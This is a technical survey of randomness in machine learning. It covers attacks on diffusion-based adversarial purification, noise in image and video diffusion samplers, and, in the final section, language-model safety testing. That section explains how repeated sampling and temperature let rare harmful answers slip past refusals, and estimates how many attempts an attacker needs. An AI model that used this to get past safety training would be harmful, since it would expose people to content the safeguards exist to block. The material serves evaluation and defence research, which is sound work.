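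The attack program used in a test is probably failing if an attacker with full access to the system does worse than one without it, if one large step works better than many small steps, or if accuracy stays above zero when the attacker may change the image without limit.

### Re-evaluations with better gradients and more averaging

Calculating DiffPure's gradient directly requires storing the results of every denoising step, which takes a lot of memory. Nie and colleagues avoided this by solving an equation that reconstructs the steps backwards. In theory this gives the exact gradient, but in practice the gradient's accuracy depends on the accuracy of the numerical solver.

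In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) calculated the gradient directly through a shortened version of the denoising process, using 200 attack steps and averaging 20 draws at each. DiffPure's accuracy fell to 46.8%, compared with 74.4% under the same attack with the reconstructed gradients. The best classifier trained on attacked images kept 66.0% in their tests, which put it 19 points ahead of DiffPure, where previously it had been 5 points behind.

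AutoAttack caused part of the overestimate. *DiffAttack* (2023) attributes AutoAttack's failure on purifiers to vanishing or exploding gradients, memory use and the large amount of randomness. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports a bug in AutoAttack's version for random defences. The program accepted an image as a successful attack if the classifier got it wrong once, but a purifier sometimes makes a mistake by chance, and the same image may get the right label on the next draw. When Liu and colleagues checked each candidate 20 times and kept the most damaging one, DiffPure's measured accuracy fell from 62.1% to 56.3%.

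Liu and colleagues also calculated exact gradients for the whole process and varied the strength of the attack. The table shows DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8 levels. All tests used the same classifier design.

| Test | Attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | AutoAttack, reconstructed gradients | 70.6% |
| Lee and Kim | 200 steps, 20 draws per step, approximate gradients | 46.8% |
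| Liu and colleagues | 20 steps, 1 draw per step, exact gradients | 69.0% |
| Liu and colleagues | 20 steps, 10 draws per step, exact gradients | 56.0% |
| Liu and colleagues | 200 steps, 20 draws per step, exact gradients | 48.9% |

With only one draw per step, even exact gradients nearly reproduce the original figure.

Li, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *ADBM*, measured 45.8% using exact gradients with 200 steps and 20 draws per step. Doubling the draws gave 45.6%, and doubling the steps gave 46.2%, both within the margin of error. This kind of attack seems to have reached its limit at about 46%, although a different kind could still do better.

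Some of the original estimates were close to later measurements. For perturbations with a total length of at most 0.5, Nie and colleagues had reported 78.6% accuracy, and Lee and Kim measured 79.5%. On ImageNet, Nie and colleagues had reported 40.9% with one classifier, and Lee and Kim measured 38.7% with the same one. But Lee and Kim's ImageNet attack used only 20 steps, which may be too few. When Liu and colleagues strengthened the attack on their own ImageNet purifier from 20 steps and 10 draws to 200 steps and 20 draws, accuracy fell from 46.9% to 35.3%. Testing 1,024 images this way took about seven days on eight graphics processors, which helps explain why weak tests remain common.

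A weak test can also mislead designers by hiding the harm a feature does to robustness. GDMP pulls the purified image back towards the input to preserve the picture's content, and this pull improved accuracy on clean images. When Lee and Kim first attacked GDMP with an approximation that ignores how the purifier changes the gradient, accuracy was about 75% with or without the pull. With direct gradients, accuracy under attack was 38.4% without the pull, 24.1% with the standard version and 6.9% with a version based on visual similarity. Keeping the output close to an attacked input presumably preserves part of the attack too.

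Adding purification to a classifier that can already withstand attacks can also lower its accuracy under attack. In Lee and Kim's tests, a classifier trained on attacked images had 69.0% accuracy under attack by itself, 58.2% with a diffusion purifier, and 53.0% when the purifier used twice as many noising steps. Nie and colleagues had reported that the combination improved accuracy under attack.

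### Attackers who know the random draws

All these attacks average over possible random draws because the attacker does not know which ones the system will use. Liu and colleagues removed this uncertainty by giving the attacker the exact random numbers for the run that decides the result, which makes the purifier deterministic from the attacker's perspective.

They tested a version of DiffPure with a smaller diffusion model on the first 1,024 images of CIFAR-10, again with changes of up to 8 levels.

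| What the attacker knows | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| None of the random draws | 47.3% |
| The noise added at the start | 45.4% |
| The noise added while denoising | 35.3% |
| All the random draws | 16.8% |

The often-repeated claim that diffusion purification is only 16.8% robust comes from the last figure. That figure was measured on a different system from the one for which Nie and colleagues reported 70.6%, so subtracting one from the other exaggerates the effect of knowing the random draws, which was about 30 percentage points in this experiment. The attacks used only 20 steps. With 200 steps and more averaging, the first figure in the table falls to 41.0%, and a longer attack might lower the last figure too.

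The main objection to this test is that real attackers seldom have this information. A system can draw its random numbers after it receives the image, from a source that nobody outside can predict. Athalye and colleagues, who showed that many random defences were weak, gave their attackers the distribution of the noise but not the values drawn. Randomness can protect a system if no single perturbation works for every draw, as in the coin-flip example in the first section.

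Purification seems to have some of this protection. Liu and colleagues fixed 128 sets of random draws, revealed them to the attacker, and searched for one perturbation that would work against all of them. The classifier's error rose much less than when the attacker faced only one set. In the defences that Athalye and colleagues broke, by contrast, a single perturbation could fool the classifier on every pass. However, Liu and colleagues used a one-step attack on 128 images, so a better search might find perturbations that work against more of the sets.

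There are also good reasons to test with known draws. Developers often fix the random seed to make their results reproducible, and an attacker who learns the seed knows every draw. Even without the seed, an attacker may be able to try repeatedly. If an attacked image gets the wrong label on 30% of draws, an attacker who tries five times has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once.

Like the shared-noise gap, the test holds the random draws fixed, so it shows whether the purifier removes the perturbation or only makes a damaging one hard to find. The averaged attacks cannot distinguish these two cases.

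Both kinds of test are fair, but for different claims. Testing with known draws, which gives 16.8%, is right for the claim that purification cleans attacked images. That figure is too pessimistic for an attacker who gets one attempt and cannot predict the draws. Knowing the draws can only help an attacker, so accuracy against the one-attempt attacker cannot be lower than accuracy with known draws. If 16.8% is close to the lowest accuracy that any attack with known draws could achieve, this purifier's one-attempt accuracy is between 17% and 41%.

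When the noise is Gaussian, the certificate from the previous section can apply to a vote over many purified copies. But at DiffPure's noise level, it would cover only short perturbations. Even if 100,000 copies all got the same label, the radius would be about 0.65, while the perturbations in the experiment above had an average length of 1.08. Lee and Kim found that combining several purification runs improved accuracy on clean images, by 8 points in one setting with 40 runs, but left accuracy under attack about the same.

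### Purified images end up farther from the original

The perturbations with an average length of 1.08 come from *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (Liu and Wei, 2025), which measured how purification changes an attacked image. On CIFAR-10, purification increased the average distance from the original image from 1.08 to 3.64. If it worked by removing the perturbation, that distance should have fallen. The largest change in any colour value rose from 8 brightness levels to about 80, and a standard measure of visual similarity to the original fell from 0.97 to 0.80. The distance also rose with several other attacks, on ImageNet, and when the perturbation was random.

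Most of this movement comes from the purifier's own noise. Liu and Wei purified many slightly different versions of one image, which formed a cloud with an average radius of 1.00 before purification. The radius grew to 3.28 when each version got fresh random draws, and shrank to 0.24 when all the versions shared the same draws. The noise caused about 170 times as much variance as the differences between the inputs did.

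In the first section's terms, purification reduces the shared-noise gap to about a quarter of its size but creates a large run-to-run spread. It moves an image and its attacked copy to almost the same place, some distance from where either started.

The shrinking does protect the classifier somewhat. When Liu and Wei fixed the random draws and let the attacker use them, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 23.7%. It was 71.9% under a simple attack that did not know the draws and 59.3% under an averaged one. Stronger averaged attacks cut accuracy to 46%, so part of the difference is due to weak attacks. On ImageNet, with changes of up to 4 levels, accuracy with fixed draws was 29.5%. That figure may be too high, because the attack used the same kind of approximate gradient that had made GDMP look three times as robust as it was.

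Liu and Wei also examined why averaging over the noise fails to recover the best attack. Each set of draws has its own most damaging direction in which to change the image, and the directions for two different sets were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.08. Averaging raised the correlation with the best direction for the actual draws only to 0.17. An averaged attack therefore targets the purifier's average behaviour, but the result depends on a single run, which has its own most damaging direction.

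They propose that an attack succeeds only if enough of its length points in the damaging direction. They tested this on 1,000 images with an ordinary classifier by gradually turning a random perturbation towards that direction. For most images, the accuracy dropped abruptly at some point. This would explain why a slightly misdirected attack can still work, while one with a correlation of 0.17 often fails.

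### Where the dampening comes from

DiffPure starts by adding noise to the picture. Two runs with the same random draws get the same noise, so the noise does not shrink the gap between them. The noising formula also scales the picture down, which shrinks the gap by about 10%, according to Liu and Wei. The rest of the shrinking happens while the diffusion model removes the noise.

At each denoising step, the model moves the image towards pictures that it considers more probable. A simplified case shows how this affects a perturbation. Suppose that images vary along some directions with variance 1 and along others with variance 0.1, and that the distribution is Gaussian. A step of size h towards more probable images multiplies a gap by

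1 − h / variance.

For h = 0.05, each step multiplies the gap by 0.95 in the directions where images vary widely and by 0.5 in the others. After ten steps, 60% of the gap remains in the first group and 0.1% in the second. Real images vary widely in relatively few directions, so the model removes most of a random perturbation but much less of one that turns the picture into another plausible picture.

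Liu and Wei predicted the accuracy against known draws fairly well from the amount of shrinking alone. Shrinking a change of 8 levels to 23% of its size leaves a change of about 1.8 levels, which a classifier can withstand for some images. For the standard purifier, they predicted an accuracy of 26.0%, and the measured accuracy was 23.7%. For a version without fresh noise in the denoising steps, they predicted 10.6%, and the measured accuracy was 10.9%.

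A third version skipped the initial noise and ran only the denoising steps. It shrank perturbations more than the other two versions and kept 34.9% accuracy when the attacker knew the random draws, although the calculation had predicted 40.9%. If the initial noise masked the perturbation, this version should have been the least robust.

### Fresh noise in the denoising steps

Stronger attacks change the comparison that first suggested randomness was essential. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 for purifiers that use noise only at the start and for those that also add fresh noise while denoising.

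| Test | With fresh noise | Without fresh noise |
|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues, AutoAttack | 70.6% | 39.9% |
| Lee and Kim, usual initial noise | 44.8% | 37.2% |
| Lee and Kim, twice as many noising steps | 50.4% | 51.3% |
| Li and colleagues, 100 denoising steps | 45.8% | 41.2% |
| Li and colleagues, 5 denoising steps | 31.3% | 42.2% |
| Liu and Wei, attacker knows the draws | 23.7% | 10.9% |

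In 2022, fresh noise appeared to add 31 points to robustness. With better attacks and the usual settings, it adds 5 to 8. Between 2022 and the later tests, measured robustness hardly changed for purifiers without fresh noise but fell by about 25 points for those with it, as one would expect if the noise had distorted the original test.

Adding fresh noise keeps some of its advantage even when the attacker knows the random draws, so confusing the attacker cannot explain all of it. The standard equations suggest that the rest may come from a stronger pull towards probable images. This pull is twice as strong with fresh noise as without it, because the denoising process also has to remove the noise it adds. The stronger pull shrinks the gap between two runs with the same draws. Liu and Wei measured a remaining gap of 23% with fresh noise and 28% without it.

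Fresh noise is useful only with enough denoising steps. When Li and colleagues cut the number of steps from 100 to 5, accuracy on clean images fell from 90.5% to 68.8% with fresh noise but only from 93.5% to 92.4% without it. With so few steps, the purifier's own noise causes errors.

Many designers have nevertheless tried adding more randomness. Liu and colleagues put an extra random correction into DiffPure's denoising steps, which raised accuracy under an averaged attack from 56.0% to 59.8% but lowered accuracy on clean images from 89.3% to 85.3%. *Random Sampling for Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) replaced all the noise at every step instead of part of it, and accuracy under an averaged attack rose steadily with the share of fresh noise. *NADD* (2026) also proposes amplifying the noise. Accuracy under an averaged attack can rise because more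 of the perturbation is removed or because the gradient is less predictable, so these gains also need to be tested with known draws.

### Training the purifier to remove attacks

Li and colleagues designed a purifier, ADBM, that learns from pairs of attacked and clean images rather than from clean images alone. They took an existing diffusion model and continued training it on images that contain both Gaussian noise and an attacker's perturbation.

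The training examples contain less and less of the perturbation as denoising proceeds. Relative to the picture itself, the share that remains at step t is

α(T)·(1 − α(t)) / (α(t)·(1 − α(T))),

where α(t) is the value of α at step t and T is the noisiest step. This share is 100% at step T and 0 at the end. With the usual 100 steps, it is about 26% halfway through. The model therefore learns a path from an attacked image to the clean one, whereas DiffPure depends on the initial noise having made the two nearly alike.

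Li and colleagues found that ADBM was on average 4.4 percentage points more accurate than DiffPure on CIFAR-10 under their own averaged attack, with similar accuracy on clean images. Against new types of attack, ADBM also did much better than classifiers trained on attacked images. The attacker did not have the random draws in these tests, so the results do not establish how much more of the perturbation ADBM removes.

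Liu and colleagues tested a similar kind of training with and without giving the attacker the random draws. They generated perturbations that would fool a classifier, rearranged Gaussian noise to follow the same pattern, and trained the diffusion model to remove that noise. DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 48.9% to 55.8% under the attack with 200 steps and 20 draws. Accuracy also rose when the attacker knew all the draws, so the purifier had become better at removing perturbations. On ImageNet, accuracy under the stronger averaged attack rose only from 35.3% to 35.8%. Liu and colleagues suggest that larger images may require a bigger model and more data.

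Researchers continue to develop purifiers, including *TARO* (2026), but not every recent test uses the stronger attacks. *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026) reports that DiffPure and a newer purifier, EditorClean, substantially restored accuracy under AutoAttack. The attack targeted only the classifier and did not follow gradients through the purifier. This test suits the paper's main subject, removing the protective perturbations that owners add to their pictures before publishing them, because an owner cannot adapt a picture that is already public. But the results are not evidence that either purifier would withstand an attacker who knows about it and can adapt to it.

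## Noise during image and video generation: whether later steps repair earlier errors

A diffusion model that generates a new picture uses the same kind of denoising steps as a purifier. There is usually no attacker, so the errors come from the model itself. When an early step goes slightly wrong, every later step builds on the result.

Generation starts from pure static at a high noise level t, which the sampler lowers to zero. At each step, a trained denoiser D estimates the clean picture behind the noisy picture x. The score, the direction towards more probable pictures, is then

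score = (D(x, t) − x) / t².

The same trained model can generate with or without fresh noise, as Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2022), in *Elucidating the Design Space of Diffusion-Based Generative Models*, explain. If the only random numbers are those in the starting static, the sampler follows an ordinary differential equation (ODE):

dx = −t · score · dt.

If it adds fresh noise throughout, it follows a stochastic differential equation (SDE):

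dx = −2t · score · dt + √(2t) · dB,

where dB is a fresh Gaussian draw, as in the equations for recurrent networks. The 2 in this equation is the doubled pull towards probable pictures that purifiers with fresh noise also have. With an exact score and infinitely small steps, both equations would produce the same distribution of pictures. *Convergence of Deterministic and Stochastic Diffusion-Model Samplers* (2025) describes a continuous range of equations between the two, so a designer can choose how much fresh noise to add.

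### Inherited errors and new ones

Real samplers take finite steps and use a slightly inaccurate score. At any point, the picture contains the error accumulated so far, and the next step adds a discretization error because it approximates a curved path with a straight line. *Restart Sampling for Improving Generative Processes* (Xu, Deng et al., 2023) analysed these two errors separately.

The ODE's paths are reversible and never merge, so even perfect later steps leave the inherited error unchanged, as measured by the total variation distance between the correct and erroneous distributions.

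Fresh noise can reduce the effect of an earlier error. Suppose an error has moved a nearly finished picture by 0.5 in some direction, and the sampler then adds noise with a standard deviation of 1. The total variation distance between the outcomes with and without the error falls from 100% to 2Φ(0.25) − 1, or about 20%. Later denoising cannot raise it again.

At this point the noise has only masked the error, because two runs with the same draws are still 0.5 apart. But the sampler now has to denoise from a higher noise level, and this shrinks the gap. If correct pictures vary along this direction with standard deviation s, in a Gaussian distribution around zero, following the ODE from noise level 1 back to 0 multiplies the gap by

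s / √(s² + 1).

The gap falls to 0.35 for s = 1 and to 0.05 for s = 0.1. After a second round of noise and denoising, the gaps are 0.25 and 0.005, and the total variations are 11% and 2%. As in purification, the remaining error is mostly the part that turns one plausible picture into another, which matters little to a user who did not ask for one particular picture.

Restart, the sampler that Xu and colleagues designed, works in such rounds. It follows the ODE down to a low noise level, adds a large amount of noise at once, follows the ODE down again, and repeats this K times. Their theorem has the form

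total error ≤ B · (1 − λ)^K · inherited error + (K + 1) · new error,

where B is the width of a region that contains all the pictures, and λ is the smallest overlap that the noise creates between any two of them. The inherited part shrinks exponentially with K while the new part grows steadily, so too many rounds do harm.

The theorem gives little indication of how large the benefit is for real images. In a typical CIFAR-10 setting, each round adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.29 to every colour value. Two typical pictures are about 39 apart on the same scale, so λ is practically zero. Even an error that shifts every colour value by 0.5% of its normal variation still leaves a total variation of 20% after one round of noise. The denoiser therefore probably accounts for most of the repair of larger errors, as it did in DiffPure.

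### The price in accuracy per step

In the bounds that Xu and colleagues use, discretization error is proportional to the step size for the simplest ODE sampler and to the square root of the step size for the simplest SDE sampler. Making the steps a quarter as long therefore reduces the ODE bound to a quarter but the SDE bound only to half. Restart keeps the smaller ODE error because it adds noise separately from the denoising steps.

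This comparison may be too harsh on stochastic samplers. *Stochstic Sampling for Generative Diffusion Models* (2026) points out that researchers usually take the ODE's advantage for granted, although the theory of more accurate stochastic methods is hardly developed. The square-root error rate also looks pessimistic. The strength of the noise in these equations doesn't depend on the image, and a standard result for such noise is that the simplest method's error is proportional to the step size, if the score is smooth enough.

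### Image quality and the number of steps

The usual measure of image quality is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images. Lower scores are better. Karras and colleagues improved the FID of an existing model for 64 by 64 pixel ImageNet pictures from 2.07 to 1.55 by changing only the sampler. Not all of this improvement can be attributed to noise, because they also changed the numerical method and the spacing of the steps.

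The sampler from Karras and colleagues adds a little noise at each step, never more than the picture already contains, and then takes an ODE step down from the raised noise level. Xu and colleagues compared it with other samplers on a single network that Karras and colleagues had trained on the same kind of pictures. The table gives the FID by the number of network runs per image. The Restart results used 535, 203 and 99 runs.

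| Network runs per image | No fresh noise | Standard SDE | Karras and colleagues | Restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1,000 | 2.24 | 1.89 | 1.40 | – |
| About 500 | 2.24 | 3.38 | 1.45 | 1.39 |
| About 250 | 2.24 | 11.91 | 1.50 | 1.46 |
| About 130 | 2.25 | 59.71 | 1.75 | 1.71 |
| 63 | 2.30 | – | 2.24 | – |
| 35 | 2.46 | – | 2.97 | – |

Without fresh noise, the score hardly improves beyond 63 runs, so most of the remaining error must come from the network rather than the step size. Adding noise removes much of this error if the sampler takes enough steps, but with 35 runs it makes the result worse overall.

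Noise is also less useful when the network makes fewer errors. With an older CIFAR-10 network, the noise-free sampler never got below 2.89, while Restart reached 2.27 with 75 runs and 2.11 with 519. With the better-trained network of Karras and colleagues, the noise-free sampler reached 1.97 with 35 runs, compared with 2.45 for their noisy sampler. They found that any noise from their sampler made results worse here, even with 511 runs. On ImageNet, which is more varied, noise still helped after better training, but the best amount was much smaller.

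Restart did slightly better than the noise-free sampler even with the improved CIFAR-10 network, scoring 1.90 with 43 runs of the network. But Xu and colleagues chose the best of about five configurations for each experiment, which could partly explain the 0.07 difference. Karras and colleagues also had to search for good noise settings for each model, and warned that this tuning could distort comparisons between models.

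A sampler's FID can improve because it repaired inherited errors or because it made fewer new ones. Xu and colleagues measured the two effects separately on a small artificial data set with 20 dimensions. They ran each sampler once from its own imperfect intermediate states and once from correct ones. The distance between the two sets of results measures the remaining inherited error, and the distance from the second set to the true data measures the new error. For the same amount of new error, Restart left less inherited error than the ODE or the SDE.

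Too much noise makes images lose detail. Karras and colleagues repeatedly added and removed the same amount of noise at a fixed level. At low noise levels, colours became oversaturated after about 2,000 rounds, and the pictures then broke down completely. At high levels, CIFAR-10 pictures had mostly turned black and white after 10,000 rounds, with no recognizable background. An exact denoiser, which they could calculate for a known data set, did not cause this damage. They suspect that trained denoisers remove slightly too much noise each time. Making the added noise 0.3% to 0.7% stronger partly compensated for the damage.

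### Samplers since 2025

Later work largely confirms this trade-off. The survey *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that deterministic samplers allow larger steps but carry score errors forward undamped. It also reports that guarantees for SDE samplers require a score that is accurate on average, while those for ODE samplers also require a limit on how sharply the score changes from one picture to the next. A score can have a small average error and still change sharply, and an ODE sampler has no noise to smooth out those changes.

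The trade-off also appears in discrete diffusion models, which generate text or other symbols by jumping between possible values. *On the Error-Correcting Effects of Stochasticity in Discrete Diffusion* (2026) finds that less random samplers need fewer steps but are more sensitive to accumulated errors, while more random ones often end with lower error.

Newer samplers try to add noise only where it helps. *Adaptive Stochastic Coefficients for Accelerating Diffusion Sampling* (2025) combines small, adjustable amounts of noise with deterministic steps so that even fast samplers can limit accumulated errors. *Low-Dimensional Adaptation of Rectified Flow* (2026) studies a random correction for rectified flow, a related generator that is normally deterministic. In an example with two clusters of data, the correction left fewer samples in improbable regions.

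Deterministic samplers have advantages besides speed. *On the Collapse Errors Induced by the Deterministic Sampler for Diffusion Models* (2025), which is mainly about their failures, notes that they always turn the same starting static into the same picture. This makes results reproducible and lets users blend smoothly between two pictures.

### Videos and games that feed frames back

Many video generators produce one frame or short section at a time and use earlier frames as input for the next. Fresh noise added while denoising the current frame can repair errors in that frame, but not in earlier ones. During training, the earlier frames usually come from real videos, but during generation they come from the model and contain its errors. *End-to-End Training for Autoregressive Video Diffusion via Self-Resampling* (2025) explains that a model trained only on perfect frames carries its errors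 from frame to frame until long videos fail. The same mismatch causes compounding error in controllers trained to copy an expert.

In *Diffusion Models Are Real-Time Game Engines*, Valevski, Leviathan and colleagues (2024) reduced the problem by adding Gaussian noise to the past frames during training. Their model, GameNGen, simulates the video game DOOM by predicting each frame from the previous 64 frames and the player's key presses. They chose the strength of the noise at random and gave the model the approximate strength as an extra input.

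A simple calculation shows how this teaches correction. Suppose a colour value in a still scene varies across real videos with standard deviation s, and training adds noise of standard deviation σ to its past value. The best linear prediction of the next value multiplies the noisy past value's deviation from the average by

s² / (s² + σ²).

With σ = 0.5, this factor is 0.8 for s = 1 and 0.04 for s = 0.1. A model that has learned this rule passes on only that share of an error in the past frame. If each frame adds a new error of 0.01, the accumulated error levels off at 0.05 with a factor of 0.8, whereas it would reach 1 after 100 frames if the model copied everything. But the model also shrinks real details from the past frame by the same factor.

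GameNGen's image quality fell quickly after 10 to 20 frames when the model was trained without added noise. Training with noise kept quality stable, even when Valevski and colleagues added none during play, so in that case the benefit comes from the trained weights. Giving the model the noise strength only as one of ten levels may also help. If these are equally wide, the lowest covers strengths from 0 to 0.07, so frames without noise get the same level as the slightly noisy frames the model was trained on.

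Human raters compared three-second clips the model generated after five to ten minutes of play with clips of the real game. They picked the real one 50% of the time, the rate expected from guessing. The researchers, who knew the model's weaknesses, could often tell the clips apart within seconds.

Training noise kept the frames looking like DOOM, but it did not keep a particular simulated run close to the real game. In a test on recordings of human play, the mean squared error was about four times as large after three seconds as in the first generated frame. Valevski and colleagues attribute such differences mainly to small errors in movement speed that add up.

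### Telling the model that its past is imperfect

In *Diffusion Forcing*, Chen, Marti Monso and colleagues (2024) gave every frame in a training video its own random noise level, so the model learned to predict from any mixture of clean, partly noisy and completely hidden frames. During generation, it treated the frames it had already produced as slightly noisy, so it relied on them less.

Chen and colleagues trained models on videos of Minecraft and of movement through simulated mazes. Their method stayed stable for 1,000 frames, well beyond the length of the training videos. Two comparison models with the same network design soon broke down. One was trained on clean past frames, and the other used a single noise level for the whole sequence. The evidence for this comparison is example videos, with no numerical measure of drift.

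In one experiment, a robot arm had to swap an apple and an orange, which required remembering where they had started. It succeeded 80% of the time with a clear view. When the researchers disturbed the images by adding visual distractions or covering the camera, it still succeeded 76% of the time if they marked those images as noisy. A model that could only treat the disturbed images as correct succeeded 48% of the time.

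Some systems also add real noise to past frames during generation. *Playing with Transformer at 30+ FPS via Next-Frame Diffusion* (2025) does this in a game simulator to keep the model from relying too heavily on its own output. The amount has to suit the training. *TriTD* (2026) derives a bound for video generated in sections:

error in this section ≤ ε + κ · (noise mismatch) + L · (error in the previous section).

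ε is the model's error when its input is perfect, and the mismatch is the difference between the noise levels of past frames in training and in use. The bound levels off if L is below 1 and grows exponentially if L is above 1, as the compounding error of copied controllers does. Training with noise helps if it lowers L, but adding a kind of noise the model did not train on raises the error in every section.

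### Training on the model's own frames

Gaussian noise only crudely imitates a model's real mistakes, such as a face that slowly changes shape. *BAgger* (2025) notes that adding noise to past frames reduces drift, the gradual loss of quality over a long video, but that errors still accumulate because the noisy frames differ from the ones the model produces. *In-Context Forcing* (2026) adds that this mismatch is much worse when the model uses only a few denoising steps per frame, as real-time systems do.

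*Self Forcing* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) therefore had the model generate its own past frames during training and judged the quality of the whole video. Its model matched or surpassed much slower ones that did not generate frames in order, and it ran in real time on a single graphics processor. *BAgger* also trains on the model's own output, adapting the DAgger method from imitation learning.

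These methods did not eliminate drift. *Rolling Forcing* (2025), which keeps the first frames as a permanent reference, reports that severe errors still build up in Self Forcing once a video runs past the length used in training. *Trajectory Forcing* (2026) points to colour shifts and blurring that remain even without a mismatch between training and use, so the mismatch cannot be the only cause.

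### Less drift, weaker memory

Zhang and Agrawala (2025), in *Packing Input Frame Context in Next-Frame Prediction Models for Video Generation*, describe the central difficulty as a trade-off between drifting, where errors accumulate from frame to frame, and forgetting, where information about earlier frames is lost. A model that retains past frames well also retains their errors. Adding noise to those frames interrupts the accumulation of errors but weakens the model's memory.

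The table compares versions of several methods, all built on the same video model and tested on 30-second videos. Drift is the difference in image clarity between the first and last 15% of frames, and identity measures how consistent faces remain. The last column gives ratings from human comparisons, where differences of up to 16 points count as a tie.

| Method | Drift in clarity | Identity | Human rating |
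|---|---|---|---|
| Repeatedly extending the last image | 9.5% | 73.1% | 1016 |
| Noise on past frames | 4.4% | 77.9% | 1146 |
| History guidance | 7.4% | 83.4% | 1151 |
| Fixed reference image | 2.9% | 79.5% | 1172 |
| Zhang and Agrawala's method | 2.3% | 82.1% | 1221 |

History guidance is designed to strengthen a video model's memory of past frames. It compares a prediction that uses those frames with one that hides them under noise, then exaggerates the difference. This keeps faces more consistent but also preserves errors. Adding noise to past frames led to less drift than history guidance but kept faces less consistent, and human viewers rated the two methods about equally. Compared with simply extending the last image, adding noise reduced drift and kept faces more consistent, presumably because drift itself changes faces.

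The best method in the table compresses older frames and generates the video backwards towards a known good first frame. This gives each section a reliable target, but the method cannot work in a game, where the next frame depends on what the player does. More recently, *Recast the Past* (2026) uses separate noise schedules for past and new frames in an attempt to combine stability with a memory of the whole video.

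Randomness in new frames can add to the drift, because a random draw can create an error that carries into every later frame. Noise on past frames instead makes a model rely less on old errors. *VideoMAR* (2025) generates video with a sampling temperature, as language models do, and lowers it gradually from 1 in the first frame to 0.9 in the last. This reduced the accumulated error and kept the motion smooth.

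## Safety tests of language models: failures that sampling hides or invents

Noise in an image or video generator affects every output, so any damage shows up in ordinary measurements of quality. When a language model chooses its words at random, it may give a harmful answer to a request it nearly always refuses, and that failure is much easier to miss. The same randomness can also make a model look less safe than it is.

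### How many runs it takes to find a rare failure

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to a certain request with probability p = 1%, with fresh random draws each time. It will pass a single test 99 times in 100. The probability of at least one harmful answer in n runs is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ,

which is 99.3% for n = 500. Someone who asks once will almost certainly get a refusal, and someone who asks 500 times will almost certainly get at least one harmful answer.

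A model that fails 1% of the time has a 5% chance of passing 300 runs in a row, so 300 runs without a failure show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 1%. In general, n clean runs put the rate below about 3/n. Showing that it is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean runs, and showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million.

These bounds cover only what the runs sampled, so testing one request 300 times provides no information about other requests. Testing 300 randomly chosen requests once each puts a bound on the average failure rate for requests of that kind, but a request that fails half the time has a 50% chance of passing its only run.

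Greedy decoding (temperature zero) can hide rare failures completely. If the most probable tokens lead to a refusal, the model refuses every time, barring rounding errors, so 300 runs provide little more information than one. Passing a safety test at temperature zero is therefore weak evidence that a chatbot is safe when it samples its words.

In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sampled 100 responses to each of a set of unaltered harmful requests at a temperature of 0.8. The success rate was 50% when another language model judged the responses. A model that fails on a request in only 0.7% of runs has an even chance of failing at least once in 100 runs. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that safety training makes harmful answers less likely but doesn't reliably prevent them.

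### Refusals that change between runs

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) sent 876 harmful requests to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. The requests came from two standard test sets and included no tricks for getting around safety training. Each model answered each request 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Another language model labelled every response as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance.

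Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests got more than one label across the 20 runs. The table shows how temperature affected Llama 3.1 8B. The last two rows compare one or three runs with the majority label over all five runs at that temperature. These rows use a different judge from the first row.

| Llama 3.1 8B | Temperature 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests with more than one label in five runs | 5.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 23.6% |
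| One run agrees with the majority | 98.7% | 95.1% | 92.8% | 90.3% |
| Three runs agree with the majority | 99.7% | 97.4% | 96.0% | 94.8% |

The agreement figures are slightly too high because the runs under test also helped determine the majority. They also measure only the model's usual behaviour. If a model complies once in five runs, the majority label is "refusal", and a single run that refuses counts as correct even though it misses the failure. Larsen recommends at least three runs per request, and more at higher temperatures. Three runs are often enough to find the usual response, but have only a 3% chance of catching a failure that occurs 1% of the time.

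Unstable decisions affect the average refusal rate much less than they affect results for individual requests. Suppose a model refuses 20% of the 876 requests half the time and treats each of the others the same way on every run. Two single-run tests would disagree on about 88 requests, but the overall refusal rate would vary with a standard deviation of only 0.8 percentage points. One run per request can therefore be enough to compare average refusal rates, but it can't establish that a particular request is safe.

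Some of the label changes in Larsen's data came from the judge, which also used sampling. At temperature zero, Qwen 2.5 7B gave identical responses in all five runs for 154 requests, yet the judge gave mixed labels to 9 of them. For Llama 3.1 8B, this happened with only 1 of 643 such requests. Larsen concludes that judge noise caused at least 9 of Qwen's 81 label changes at temperature zero. If the judge was equally inconsistent on Qwen's other requests, its noise alone would explain about 51 of the 81, although nine cases are too few for a precise estimate.

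The share of requests that changed label also depends on how partial answers are labelled. It averaged 24.9% across the four models, but fell to 17.8% when Larsen counted partial answers as compliance and to 11.4% when they were counted as refusals. The least stable requests concerned copyright, where it is less clear what counts as harm. For 89% of those, fewer than 80% of the runs had the same label, compared with 22% of requests about hacking and none of the 15 about self-harm.

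Larsen also estimated how many attempts an attacker would need. The median was two attempts among model-request pairs that produced at least one compliant answer in 20 runs. Half of these pairs therefore complied in at least half of their runs, so the median mostly describes requests that the model often grants. It provides little information about rare failures, which usually don't appear in 20 runs.

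### Whether a higher temperature helps attackers

In most tests, temperature makes little difference to whether a single attempt succeeds. *Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services* (Dimino, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) tested nine models with 989 prompts about fraud, market manipulation and similar subjects. When the temperature rose from 0 to 1, the attack success rate fell by 2.5 percentage points for one model and rose by 0.5 to 3.4 points for the other eight. Chance could explain most of the individual changes, but a rise in eight of the nine models suggests a small real effect.

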